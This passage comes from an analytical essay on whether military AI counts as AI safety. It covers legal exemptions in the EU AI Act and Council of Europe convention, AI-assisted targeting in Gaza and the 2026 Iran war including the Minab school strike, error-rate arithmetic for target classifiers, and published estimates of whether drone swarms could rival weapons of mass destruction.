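Khlaaf and Myers West are inconsistent about whether safety covers harm that a system is intended to cause. In one passage they write that safety is about harm or failures that arise as a system works to fulfil its purpose, "and not the intent itself". In another, they include preventing hazards "due to the system intent itself". The first wording excludes the lawful attack on the tank, while the second could include it. Their discussion of weapons testing suggests they would exclude it, since they describe the aim of testing as preventing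 casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries" within the law.

The reply therefore works for the tank case but not for the school, because nobody meant to hit a school. A court might decide whether the commander took enough care, but someone still has to measure how often the model confuses schools with command posts, and under what conditions.

The market attack is harder to place. The drone did what its user wanted, but so does a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, which most AI safety organisations consider within their remit. The user's intention alone therefore can't justify treating the two cases differently. A better reason is that the remedies differ. A company can train its chatbot to refuse the terrorist, whereas an army that controls its own drones can remove any refusals it doesn't want. Preventing unlawful attacks depends mostly on commanders,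 courts and arms-export rules, to which AI researchers may have little to add. They might still help in narrower ways, such as by designing tamper-evident records of who ordered a strike. This is an argument about tractability, so funders have to assess it project by project rather than settle it by definition.

### Whether a broad definition is still useful

If every harm from every AI system counts as AI safety, the label may no longer be very useful to a funder. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that their definition still excludes a good deal of research. It leaves out work on whether a government may legitimately use AI to make decisions, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to improve political representation, because none of this work is mainly about preventing harm.

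One of their two arguments for defining AI safety so broadly is that its usual topics have little else in common. Much of the technical work uses present-day models and would apply to harms of any size. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. Similarly, a method for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data could help with both a chatbot and an army's tank detector.

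Harding and Kirk-Giannini's other argument compares two ways of organising the field. A research community could rank projects only by how much harm they would prevent, or it could consider only catastrophic harms from future systems. The first approach can still put catastrophes at the top if that work does the most good, whereas the second will automatically pass over some projects that would have prevented more harm. They conclude that any narrower definition would probably make the field less effective. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, likewise calls for the field to recognise a wider range of harms and of people harmed.

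The comparison assumes that the broad community can judge all its options well. A fund with three staff who understand language models may be bad at judging a proposal on missile warning or drone crew training, and would need time and outside advice to improve. A narrow remit avoids this work but misses some good projects. The broad definition is more convincing as a description of what the field has in common than as a rule for every fund within it. A specialist fund can leave targeting errors to someone better qualified, but it would be wrong to deny that they are an AI safety problem.

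### The European exemptions

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as public or private bodies sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, reports that negotiators settled the exemption in the final stages of their talks. It warns that national security is hard to separate in practice from ordinary public security, where the Act does apply.

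*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives the reasons for the military exemption. It cites the EU's founding treaty, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of member states, and the special character of national and EU defence policy. It adds that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The recital does not suggest that military AI is safe or that its harms are small.

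The exemption depends on use, so the Act can cover one use of a product and not another. If a company sells a chatbot to both hospitals and armies, it must make the product comply with the Act, although the army's use remains exempt. A military system that someone later uses for policing or humanitarian work comes under the Act for that use. All four cases above are exempt as military uses, but the chatbot is the most likely to have gone through some of the Act's checks, because it probably has civilian customers too.

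In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence". In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says that the drafters took this language from the organisation's own statute, which places national defence outside its remit. The reason for the exclusion therefore predates modern AI and is unrelated to it. The explanatory report also says that international law still applies to military AI.

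The convention treats national security separately. Countries that join need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The European Commission (2025) gave the same account of both exclusions when it proposed that the EU conclude the convention. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal commentary, calls the national security provision a "blanket exemption" and argues that unclear scope could undermine the convention's purpose.

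### The International AI Safety Report

The report series that Bengio chairs gave a different reason. It began after governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that military uses of narrow AI, including lethal autonomous weapons, were "covered in other fora" and outside its scope. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept that exclusion in nearly the same words. Both passages are about narrow AI, so they do not clearly exclude an army's use of a chatbot.

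The scope statement of the 2026 edition doesn't mention military AI. It limits the report to general-purpose AI and to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. That still excludes most drones and many targeting systems, but because of the kind of software they run rather than their military use. The chapter headings include cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, reliability and loss of control, but there is no separate heading for war.

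The 2026 report is meant to complement broader assessments, such as those of a new UN scientific panel on AI. It lists human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as examples of broader concerns. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that sets out the panel's work, limits it to the "non-military domain". The two main international scientific assessments of AI therefore both leave out narrow military systems, the first because of the kind of AI it covers and the second because of an express rule. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in other forums, including the CCW, but those negotiations don't replace a regular scientific review of the evidence.

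### What a legal exemption tells a private funder

A private foundation can ignore most of these reasons. The EU and the Council of Europe exempted defence because their members had not given them power over it. A foundation has no such limit unless its charter or donors impose one, so the exemptions don't show that military AI lies outside AI safety. The EU also claims that international law is a better framework, but that claim is about which rules should govern lethal force, not who should test the software or pay for research on it.

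The claim that other forums cover the subject is more relevant, because a funder can check it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control needs technical research as well as diplomacy, for instance on how one state could verify that another is keeping its promises, and that AI researchers should take a leading role. It adds that a focus on superintelligent AI may not adequately address the immediate dangers of military systems. If the paper is right, the existence of a diplomatic forum is a reason to fund work that would help it succeed, though a funder can more safely leave the subject to arms-control bodies if they already have the engineers they need.

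Exemptions also affect how a funder should score a project for neglectedness and tractability. No AI Act regulator will inspect a targeting model that only armies use, so independent testing of such models could be unusually valuable. But states deliberately keep control of defence, and researchers may never get access to the model. Work on general-purpose models that companies also sell to civilians avoids part of this problem, because researchers can test the civilian version and the Act gives its developer a legal reason to fix what they find. However, a good result in an office or hospital would not show that the model is fit to choose targets.

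## AI-assisted targeting: does it kill more people or fewer?

The death toll of an air campaign is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of deaths per strike. AI could make each strike less deadly, for example by helping officers tell a barracks from a clinic. It could also help them find targets faster and so carry out many more strikes. People who think military AI saves lives mostly focus on deaths per strike, while critics worry more about the number of strikes. Recent wars provide fairly good evidence that AI speeds up targeting, but much less evidence about whether it makes strikes less deadly.

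### The six steps of a strike

A strike prepared with a decision-support system goes through roughly six steps, though armies divide the work differently. The first is data collection, in which satellites, drones, intercepted calls and informants supply information for databases of people and places. Some entries are wrong from the start, and others become wrong when a building changes use or a militant gives away a phone. Software repeats these errors unless it has other data to compare the entries with. Analysts can recheck old entries, but a fast campaign leaves them little time, and people tend to trust an official record.

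The software then classifies objects or scores people. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 figures showing that the Pentagon's Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Current versions are probably better, but a flaw in a model can do more damage than a flaw in one analyst's judgement, because the model may misread every similar image in the same way, thousands of times a day.

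The next step is nomination, which turns labels and scores into a list of proposed targets. Someone has to decide how high a score must be before a person goes on the list. If commanders want more targets, they can lower the cut-off, but this adds the people whose labels are least certain. If the list shows only names and locations, doubtful cases also look the same as strong ones.

A human then reviews the list. Suppose 1,000 targets need checking in a day. At two hours each, the work would take 250 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under six hours. Faster software therefore speeds up the campaign only if the army hires many more reviewers or lets them spend less time on each target.

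Automation bias makes short reviews riskier. In the Iraq war in 2003, the software of US Patriot batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy jet as missiles, and the batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. In an experiment on the bias published in 2024 by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with the help of advice. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-trust it, while those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. The effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public doing an exercise, so the results don't show how often a trained officer would approve a bad target.

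An attack can go wrong even if the target is correct. The bomb may be too large, or a family may have arrived since the last drone image. Speed can help because less is likely to change in a shorter delay between the image and the explosion. Software can also suggest a smaller weapon or a better angle.

Finally, the army assesses the damage. An assessment made only from the air can miss people under rubble, and an analyst who assumes that everyone killed was a militant will make the software look more accurate than it is. If engineers then train the next version on those records, its training data will include these errors. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

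The Pentagon has cut back on that checking. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased report on the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

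### What a 10 per cent error rate means

Suppose an army applies a classifier to 100,000 people, of whom 2 per cent, or 2,000, are combatants. The classifier correctly flags 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Others | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 88,400 | 100,000 |

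Although the classifier seems accurate, only 1,800 of the 11,600 people it flags (about 16 per cent) are combatants, because non-combatants outnumber combatants 49 to 1 in the population.

Human review could remove many of these errors. If reviewers reject 80 per cent of the wrongly flagged people and keep all the combatants, the list still contains 1,960 non-combatants, more than the 1,800 combatants. If automation bias leads reviewers to reject only 20 per cent, 7,840 non-combatants remain.

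In a camp of 1,000 people, half of them combatants, the same classifier would flag 450 combatants and 50 others, so 90 per cent of its flags would be right. A test in the camp would therefore greatly overstate how often its flags would be right in a city. For 90 per cent of flags to be right among the original 100,000 people, the army would have to reduce the false-flag rate from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

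### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Much of what the public knows about AI targeting in Gaza comes from anonymous Israeli officers. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six of them. They described Lavender as software that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. In the first weeks of the war, officers could adopt its lists without looking at the underlying data. One said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

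According to Abraham, the army approved this use after checking several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. This figure covers only people the software had already marked, so it differs from the false-flag rate in the example above. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. Some had the same name as a militant, or a phone that had once belonged to one. The check compared Lavender with the army's own intelligence, so it would have missed any error the two shared.

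Other choices affected how many people died in each strike. According to Nordot, the officers said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior member of Hamas, and as many as 100 to kill a commander. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Common Dreams, likewise found that officers could risk up to 20 civilians per strike, with a daily limit of 500 that the army lifted after a few days. Abraham reported that the army preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, to save its more expensive weapons. Another system, Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a marked man came home, often to his family, according to The Conversation. Even if the software located these men accurately, using it this way would make each strike deadlier.

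The Gospel, or Habsora, proposes buildings rather than people as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said the military had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but with the new software could find 100 a day, half of which it attacked. This is an official's claim about proposed targets, not an independent count, but it is unusually direct evidence of how much faster targeting could become.

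The Israeli military denies much of the Lavender account. In a statement to The Guardian in April 2024, it said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law. It also rejected the claim that its policy was to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It has been more open about the Gospel, which it has described as producing recommendations for human analysts.

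Both sides agree that software linked people to armed groups and that humans approved the strikes. They disagree about whether officers treated the output as a kill list and how carefully they checked it. Testimony from six officers can't establish how a whole army behaved, but the separate reporting on casualty limits makes their account more credible. Israel has not published review times and error rates, which could settle part of the dispute.

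Even if the officers are right, it is hard to say how many deaths AI caused. A rule that allowed 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter would have been deadly without Lavender too. But an army can apply such a rule only to people it has found, and Lavender supplied thousands of names.

### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The first public confirmation that the US military had used Maven to help find targets for particular strikes came in February 2024, according to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths. Those strikes hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Two years later, Maven supported a far larger campaign in the war on Iran. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) says Maven combines data from many sources, and that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them.

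US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the air campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, and Israel struck over 750 more, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Accounts differ on how many of the US targets AI found. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. But CSIS says US forces were working through a long-standing target list kept by Central Command, the US headquarters for the region. Both could be right if the software ranked and prepared sites that humans had listed years earlier. In that case, AI mostly sped up the last stages of the work, and any old mistakes in the list carried over.

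### The Minab school

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Early reports gave a death toll of about 170. Airwars (2026) has since identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children, while an Iranian prosecutor counted 156.

According to the most detailed accounts, US intelligence data was out of date. The US had listed the site as a military compound for years. Walls separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main database. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline overstates the findings, which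 also include old intelligence and staff cuts among the causes.

The disagreement is about what the software should have done. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials say people were at fault. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, similarly blames how the Pentagon chooses targets and considers the presence of AI irrelevant. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in that data, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

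But officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that staff had relied too much on AI. Maven let them do in minutes what had taken hours, and some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. This is a slightly unusual form of automation bias, since people trusted the software to do a check that its maker says it was not meant to do. The command's civilian harm team had also shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the site.

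CNN's sources, however, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg and CNN may both be right, because a general warning that a record is seven years old is different from an alert that a particular building looks like a school. But if CNN's sources are correct, better software alone would not have saved the children.

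Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. This explanation is more convincing than either blaming the software or clearing it of blame. The wrong database entry was a human error, and it could have led to the same strike in a slower war. But an army that had to prepare each target by hand would probably have hit fewer sites that day, and someone would have had more time to notice the playground.

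The Pentagon has published very little about the strike. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a part (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That month US officials said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November (O'Connor).

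However, it has changed the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. AI might save lives this way, since software could compare thousands of old entries with recent images, which no team of analysts has time to do.

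### The case that machines would kill fewer people

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of the argument that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argues that soldiers shoot civilians partly because they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It can also combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and record what the soldiers around it do, which might discourage them from committing crimes.

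Arkin compared robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot could improve on that record without being perfect. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software in the robot that would block any attack that broke the laws of war. He later supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet the required standard.

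The 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 fits this argument well. The crew of a US warship, the *Vincennes*, mistook the airliner for an attacking jet and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending. Arkin thought they had fitted new information to what they already expected.

Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, is more sceptical of human judgement in war. Soldiers learn to fight by procedure, and an artillery strike involves so many people that nobody stops to consider whether it is moral. If so, replacing some of those people with software may not remove much moral deliberation. *On AI Weapons* (2019), a longer follow-up on the EA Forum, concluded with considerable uncertainty that autonomous weapons were more likely to be a good development than a bad one.

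Bogosian also considers whether leaders would start more wars if they could send machines instead of soldiers. If half of those killed in a typical war are civilians, replacing all the soldiers with machines and changing nothing else would halve the deaths in each war. Total deaths would then rise only if the number of wars more than doubled. Bogosian's own model uses the same 50 per cent figure and compares the cost to a country of losing soldiers with the cost of losing equivalent machines. In that model, total deaths would rise only if the difference exceeded a third of the whole cost of war. Bogosian doesn't claim to know whether the difference is that large for real countries.

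Supporters of AI weapons can add that better information lets an army use smaller bombs and time its strikes better, and that an army without precise weapons may use heavy artillery instead.

These arguments are strong, but they apply less well to the systems armies used in Gaza and Iran. Arkin's robots replace frightened soldiers under fire, whereas Lavender and Maven assist officers who are usually far from the fighting. Those officers may be tired or rushed, but they rarely choose the wrong building in self-defence. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI that merely copies existing military tasks could speed up this kind of error.

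Arkin's and Bogosian's arguments are also in tension. Arkin expects robots to do better because soldiers break the rules under stress. But if soldiers mostly follow procedures, as Bogosian says, robots have less misconduct to prevent. The remaining deaths come from bad procedures and bad information, which software can either correct or repeat.

One commenter on Bogosian's post suggested that automation might prevent many small mistakes but make rare, very large ones more likely. Bogosian replied that humans also behave unpredictably, and that armies would not want machines that made serious errors much more often than people. That is probably true of errors that kill an army's own troops, but it is less reassuring about errors that kill foreign civilians, which an army may not count or may consider acceptable. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they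 don't get them.

Bogosian opposes a ban but concludes that people concerned about AI should help test military systems and set standards for them, partly because the results might carry over to civilian AI. If machines really could spare many civilians, AI safety funders would have a reason to help make that happen rather than stay out of the subject.

### More strikes, fewer deaths in each

Suppose that without AI an army carries out 1,000 strikes that kill an average of two civilians each, or 2,000 in total. AI halves the average to one death per strike but lets the army carry out 3,000 strikes, so civilian deaths rise to 3,000. With only 1,500 strikes, they would have fallen to 1,500. If AI halves deaths per strike, it reduces civilian deaths as long as the army carries out fewer than twice as many strikes. If it cuts deaths per strike by 20 per cent, a 25 per cent increase in strikes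 is enough to cancel the benefit.

No public study measures both quantities with and without AI, but published counts allow a rough comparison of recent campaigns. The first four rows below use figures from Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). The last row combines CSIS's count of targets with the minimum death toll in a brief co-written by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Several strikes may hit one target, so the number of targets may differ from the number of strikes.

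| Campaign | Targets hit | Civilians killed | Civilians per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from October 2023 | 11,000 by 1 November | More than 6,000 in the first month | About 0.5 |
| Lebanon, first day of escalation, September 2024 | 1,600 | At least 271 | About 0.17 |
| Yemen, 52 days in 2025 | More than 1,000 | At least 258 | About 0.26 |
| Iran, 12 days in June 2025 | 900 | More than 200 | About 0.22 |
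| Iran, from 28 February 2026 | More than 15,000 by day 14 | At least 1,443 by day 24 | Below 0.10 |

The 2026 campaign in Iran killed over 60 per cent fewer recorded civilians per target than the US campaign in Yemen, but over five times as many in total, in less than half the time, because the US and Israel hit so many more targets. Critics worry about this pattern, though we can't tell from these figures whether AI caused either change. Israel took part in the Iranian campaign but not the US one in Yemen, and the Iranian targets included many air defence sites, some of which may have been far from homes. The recorded death toll in Iran was also a minimum that its compilers expected to rise.

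Israel reportedly used AI heavily in Gaza, yet that campaign has the highest ratio of deaths to targets in the table. Using AI does not guarantee fewer deaths, because crowded neighbourhoods, large bombs and permissive casualty rules can outweigh any gain in accuracy. The ratio is approximate, since the periods for targets and deaths differ by about a week.

There is better evidence that AI raises the number of strikes. Airwars reports that before October 2023, air forces rarely reported hitting more than 250 targets in a day. It also cites +972's finding that Israel used to run out of valuable targets in Gaza when it hit 100 to 200 a day, until the Gospel helped it find more. Software removed that limit in Gaza, but not everywhere. In Iran, the US pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day, and CSIS thinks one reason was that developing new targets takes time. Aircraft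 also needed maintenance and crews needed rest.

A faster campaign may end a war sooner and save lives overall, which a count of deaths per day would miss. But in the Iran war, the US had hit 13,000 targets by early April, and the fighting was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. One war can't settle the question, but a funder shouldn't assume that more strikes mean a shorter war.

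### What no public data can show

Even the number of dead is uncertain. *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026), by the human rights group Hengaw, implies that about 13 per cent of those killed in the first 40 days of the 2026 war were civilians. Another group, HRANA, counted 3,636 dead by 7 April, including 1,701 civilians and 714 people not yet identified, according to *Iran Says Nearly Half of Iranians Killed by US-Israeli Bombing Campaign Were*, so at least 47 per cent of its total were civilians. The two counts differ much more on soldiers than on civilians, so a claim that strikes were "precise" could depend on which count a person chose.

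Official figures don't settle whether AI-assisted targeting kills more people or fewer. The Pentagon says its operations killed 153 civilians in all of 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026), but Airwars counted at least 258 in the Yemen campaign alone.

No army has published records of which targets AI proposed, how often reviewers rejected them, how long the reviews took, or how many of the people killed turned out to be the wrong ones. Without those records, outsiders can't compare AI-assisted strikes with similar strikes that humans planned alone, or tell how many strikes an army would have carried out without the software.

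Armies could find out much of this themselves. They could record each recommendation and the reviewer's decision, investigate a random sample of strikes afterwards, and add known errors to practice lists to see whether reviewers catch them. Outside researchers could run the last test with retired officers and invented targets, without access to secret data. This would measure automation bias in people who have chosen real targets.

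The formula also affects which technical projects a funder should prefer. A better classifier might reduce wrong identifications, but an army could use it to justify shorter reviews and more strikes, and total deaths might rise. A tool that only takes targets off existing lists, for example by identifying schools and clinics, is safer because it can prevent deaths without adding new targets.

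## Can drone swarms become weapons of mass destruction?

A drone swarm is a large number of drones that coordinate with one another, so that a few people can direct them all. Some AI safety researchers think swarms could let a handful of people kill as many as an atomic bomb does, at a similar price. If they are right, military AI could cause a catastrophe without first starting a nuclear war, and even a funder who cares only about the largest risks would have to consider it. The war in Ukraine has shown that countries can build drones by the million, but that using them has so far taken tens of thousands of people.

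### Official and proposed definitions

A UN commission drew up the best-known definition of a weapon of mass destruction in 1948. The definition covers atomic and radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. A drone swarm could qualify under the last category, but only if it were about as destructive as the others.

The US armed forces limit the term "weapons of mass destruction" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and exclude any delivery vehicle that can be separated from the weapon. A swarm armed with bullets or small explosives would not qualify even if it killed 100,000 people. US criminal law also covers ordinary bombs and grenades. Prosecutors charged one of the Boston Marathon bombers under this law for the 2013 attack, which killed three people. A single armed drone might qualify under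 it too, so the legal label is a poor guide to how dangerous swarms are.

Anthony Aguirre proposed a different test in the Future of Life Institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. He says the key feature of a weapon of mass destruction is that one person's decision can directly kill many people "with very little additional support structure" and no need for an army. Guns, tanks and aircraft fail because the number of deaths rises roughly in line with the number of people using them. Aguirre thinks some autonomous weapons designed to kill people would pass easily. He is less worried about those that attack crewed vehicles, since their targets are more likely to be military.

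Unlike the official definitions, this one reflects the fact that a leader who needs thousands of soldiers for a massacre also needs their obedience. But "many" could mean 50 deaths or 50,000, and it is unclear who counts as support. Twelve men flew the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, killing at least 140,000 people, but more than 100,000 people had worked on the project that built the bomb. The definition makes most sense if it counts only the people needed to carry out an attack.

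Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, argues that only some swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. He includes armed, fully autonomous swarms because they could do mass harm with no human control over who dies. Maas and colleagues quote his view that swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but probably not most other major nuclear weapons. A fleet of 10,000 drones, each with its own pilot, would not meet his definition or Aguirre's, however many people it killed.

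### Aguirre's estimate

In 2020 Aguirre estimated what such an attack might cost. He thought that mass production and near-future technology could bring the price of a small armed drone down to $100. If half the drones succeed, each death takes two of them and costs $200. He then doubled the cost to allow for delivery:

cost per death = (price per drone ÷ share that succeed) × 2 = ($100 ÷ 0.5) × 2 = $400

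At that rate, 100,000 deaths would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. A million deaths would take 2 million drones and cost $400 million.

For comparison, Aguirre cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. Nuclear warheads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars each, and at $50 million, such a strike would cost $250 per death. Aguirre claimed that swarms would be about as cost-effective as nuclear weapons to make and use, but far cheaper to develop. He also expected technology to improve swarms much more than nuclear weapons.

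The cost per death depends heavily on the drone's price and success rate. If a drone costs $400 and one in ten succeeds, each death costs $8,000, or 20 times Aguirre's figure.

### The reply from Maas and colleagues

Maas and colleagues replied that states already have other ways to kill on this scale. They cited estimates of $4.9 million for a US B61 nuclear bomb, excluding the aircraft that carries it, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. Swarms might therefore be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically. Swarms could still appeal to states that cannot get nuclear weapons, because making drones depends less on internationally controlled materials.

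The paper also cites a 1969 UN study that put the cost of causing civilian casualties at about $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons and $800 with nuclear ones. These figures are not much help here because they don't give a cost per death, and Maas and colleagues consider them outdated.

Their main practical objection was about production. In 2019 the defence information company Janes forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and more than 80,000 surveillance drones over the next decade. The civilian market was much larger, at about 5 million drones in 2020. They wrote that an attack that killed a million people could "come into range" if all the civilian drone factories switched to weapons, but they saw the small military market as a sign that this would be difficult.

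Maas and colleagues considered several replies. Each drone could carry a weapon that kills many people, but then the supply of that weapon would limit the number of armed drones. Prices might fall, or a state that expected to fight an equally strong enemy might greatly increase production. The US Navy had already discussed how to deal with swarms of up to a million drones. Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms might one day cause mass casualties in cities but were unlikely in the near future to kill a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe. They added that this could change with political, economic or technological conditions.

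### Production since 2019

Production has since risen sharply. Ukraine made 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026, according to Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. FPV drones are small, and a pilot steers them by watching video from an onboard camera. Firsov's figure is not an official count, but even half of it would be about 50 times the number of attack and surveillance drones that Janes expected the whole world to buy in ten years. Janes was probably counting larger military aircraft, which would make its forecast a poor guide to the production of cheap drones.

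Official purchasing figures also show rapid growth. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of about 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the title, and the figure covers deliveries to one agency rather than national production.

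Russia's output is harder to establish, but its losses suggest a rough minimum. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026) reports nearly 24,000 multirotor drones and more than 35,000 fixed-wing drones hit in August 2026. At that rate Russia would lose about 700,000 in a year, excluding those that reached their targets or crashed. August was a record month for multirotor drones, so the yearly figure may be lower.

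On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take 2 million drones, or about three months of Ukraine's reported production. Manufacturing capacity therefore no longer rules out an attack on that scale, although FPV drones flown by human pilots are not the autonomous weapons Aguirre had in mind.

### Drones' share of casualties

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) that Ukraine's drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October 2026, about 1,000 a day. The ministry says it has video of every hit and that a separate government body checks the footage. But units earn points they can exchange for equipment when a hit is verified, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as possible.

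President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in March that drones caused 90 per cent of Russian losses at the front, according to NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* (2026). The share is lower in monthly figures. The ministry attributes 27,072 casualties to drones in June, about 69 per cent of the 39,490 reported by Ukraine's General Staff and cited in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026). For August, drones account for 29,554 of the 42,020 casualties given in Mukhina's *42,020 troops, 1,827 artillery systems, 89 tanks* (2026), or about 70 per cent. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the drone count includes only confirmed hits while the total is an estimate.

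These numbers show that drones can kill and wound people on a very large scale, but not that they could do it quickly. The 302,000 casualties, many of whom survived, accumulated over nearly ten months of fighting along a long front.

More drones also haven't led to proportionally more casualties. The ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) reports that confirmed drone hits of all kinds rose from 105,798 in January to 200,218 in June. Over the same period, casualties from drones fell by about 8 per cent. Many of the extra hits were presumably on vehicles, shelters and other drones. Soldiers also adapt. Firsov says that Russia used to attack in groups of 30 to 50 people, but that the number of drones changed this. Aguirre's estimate leaves out such adaptation, since he assumed that killing the hundred-thousandth person would cost no more than killing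 the first.

### Where the $1,000 figure comes from

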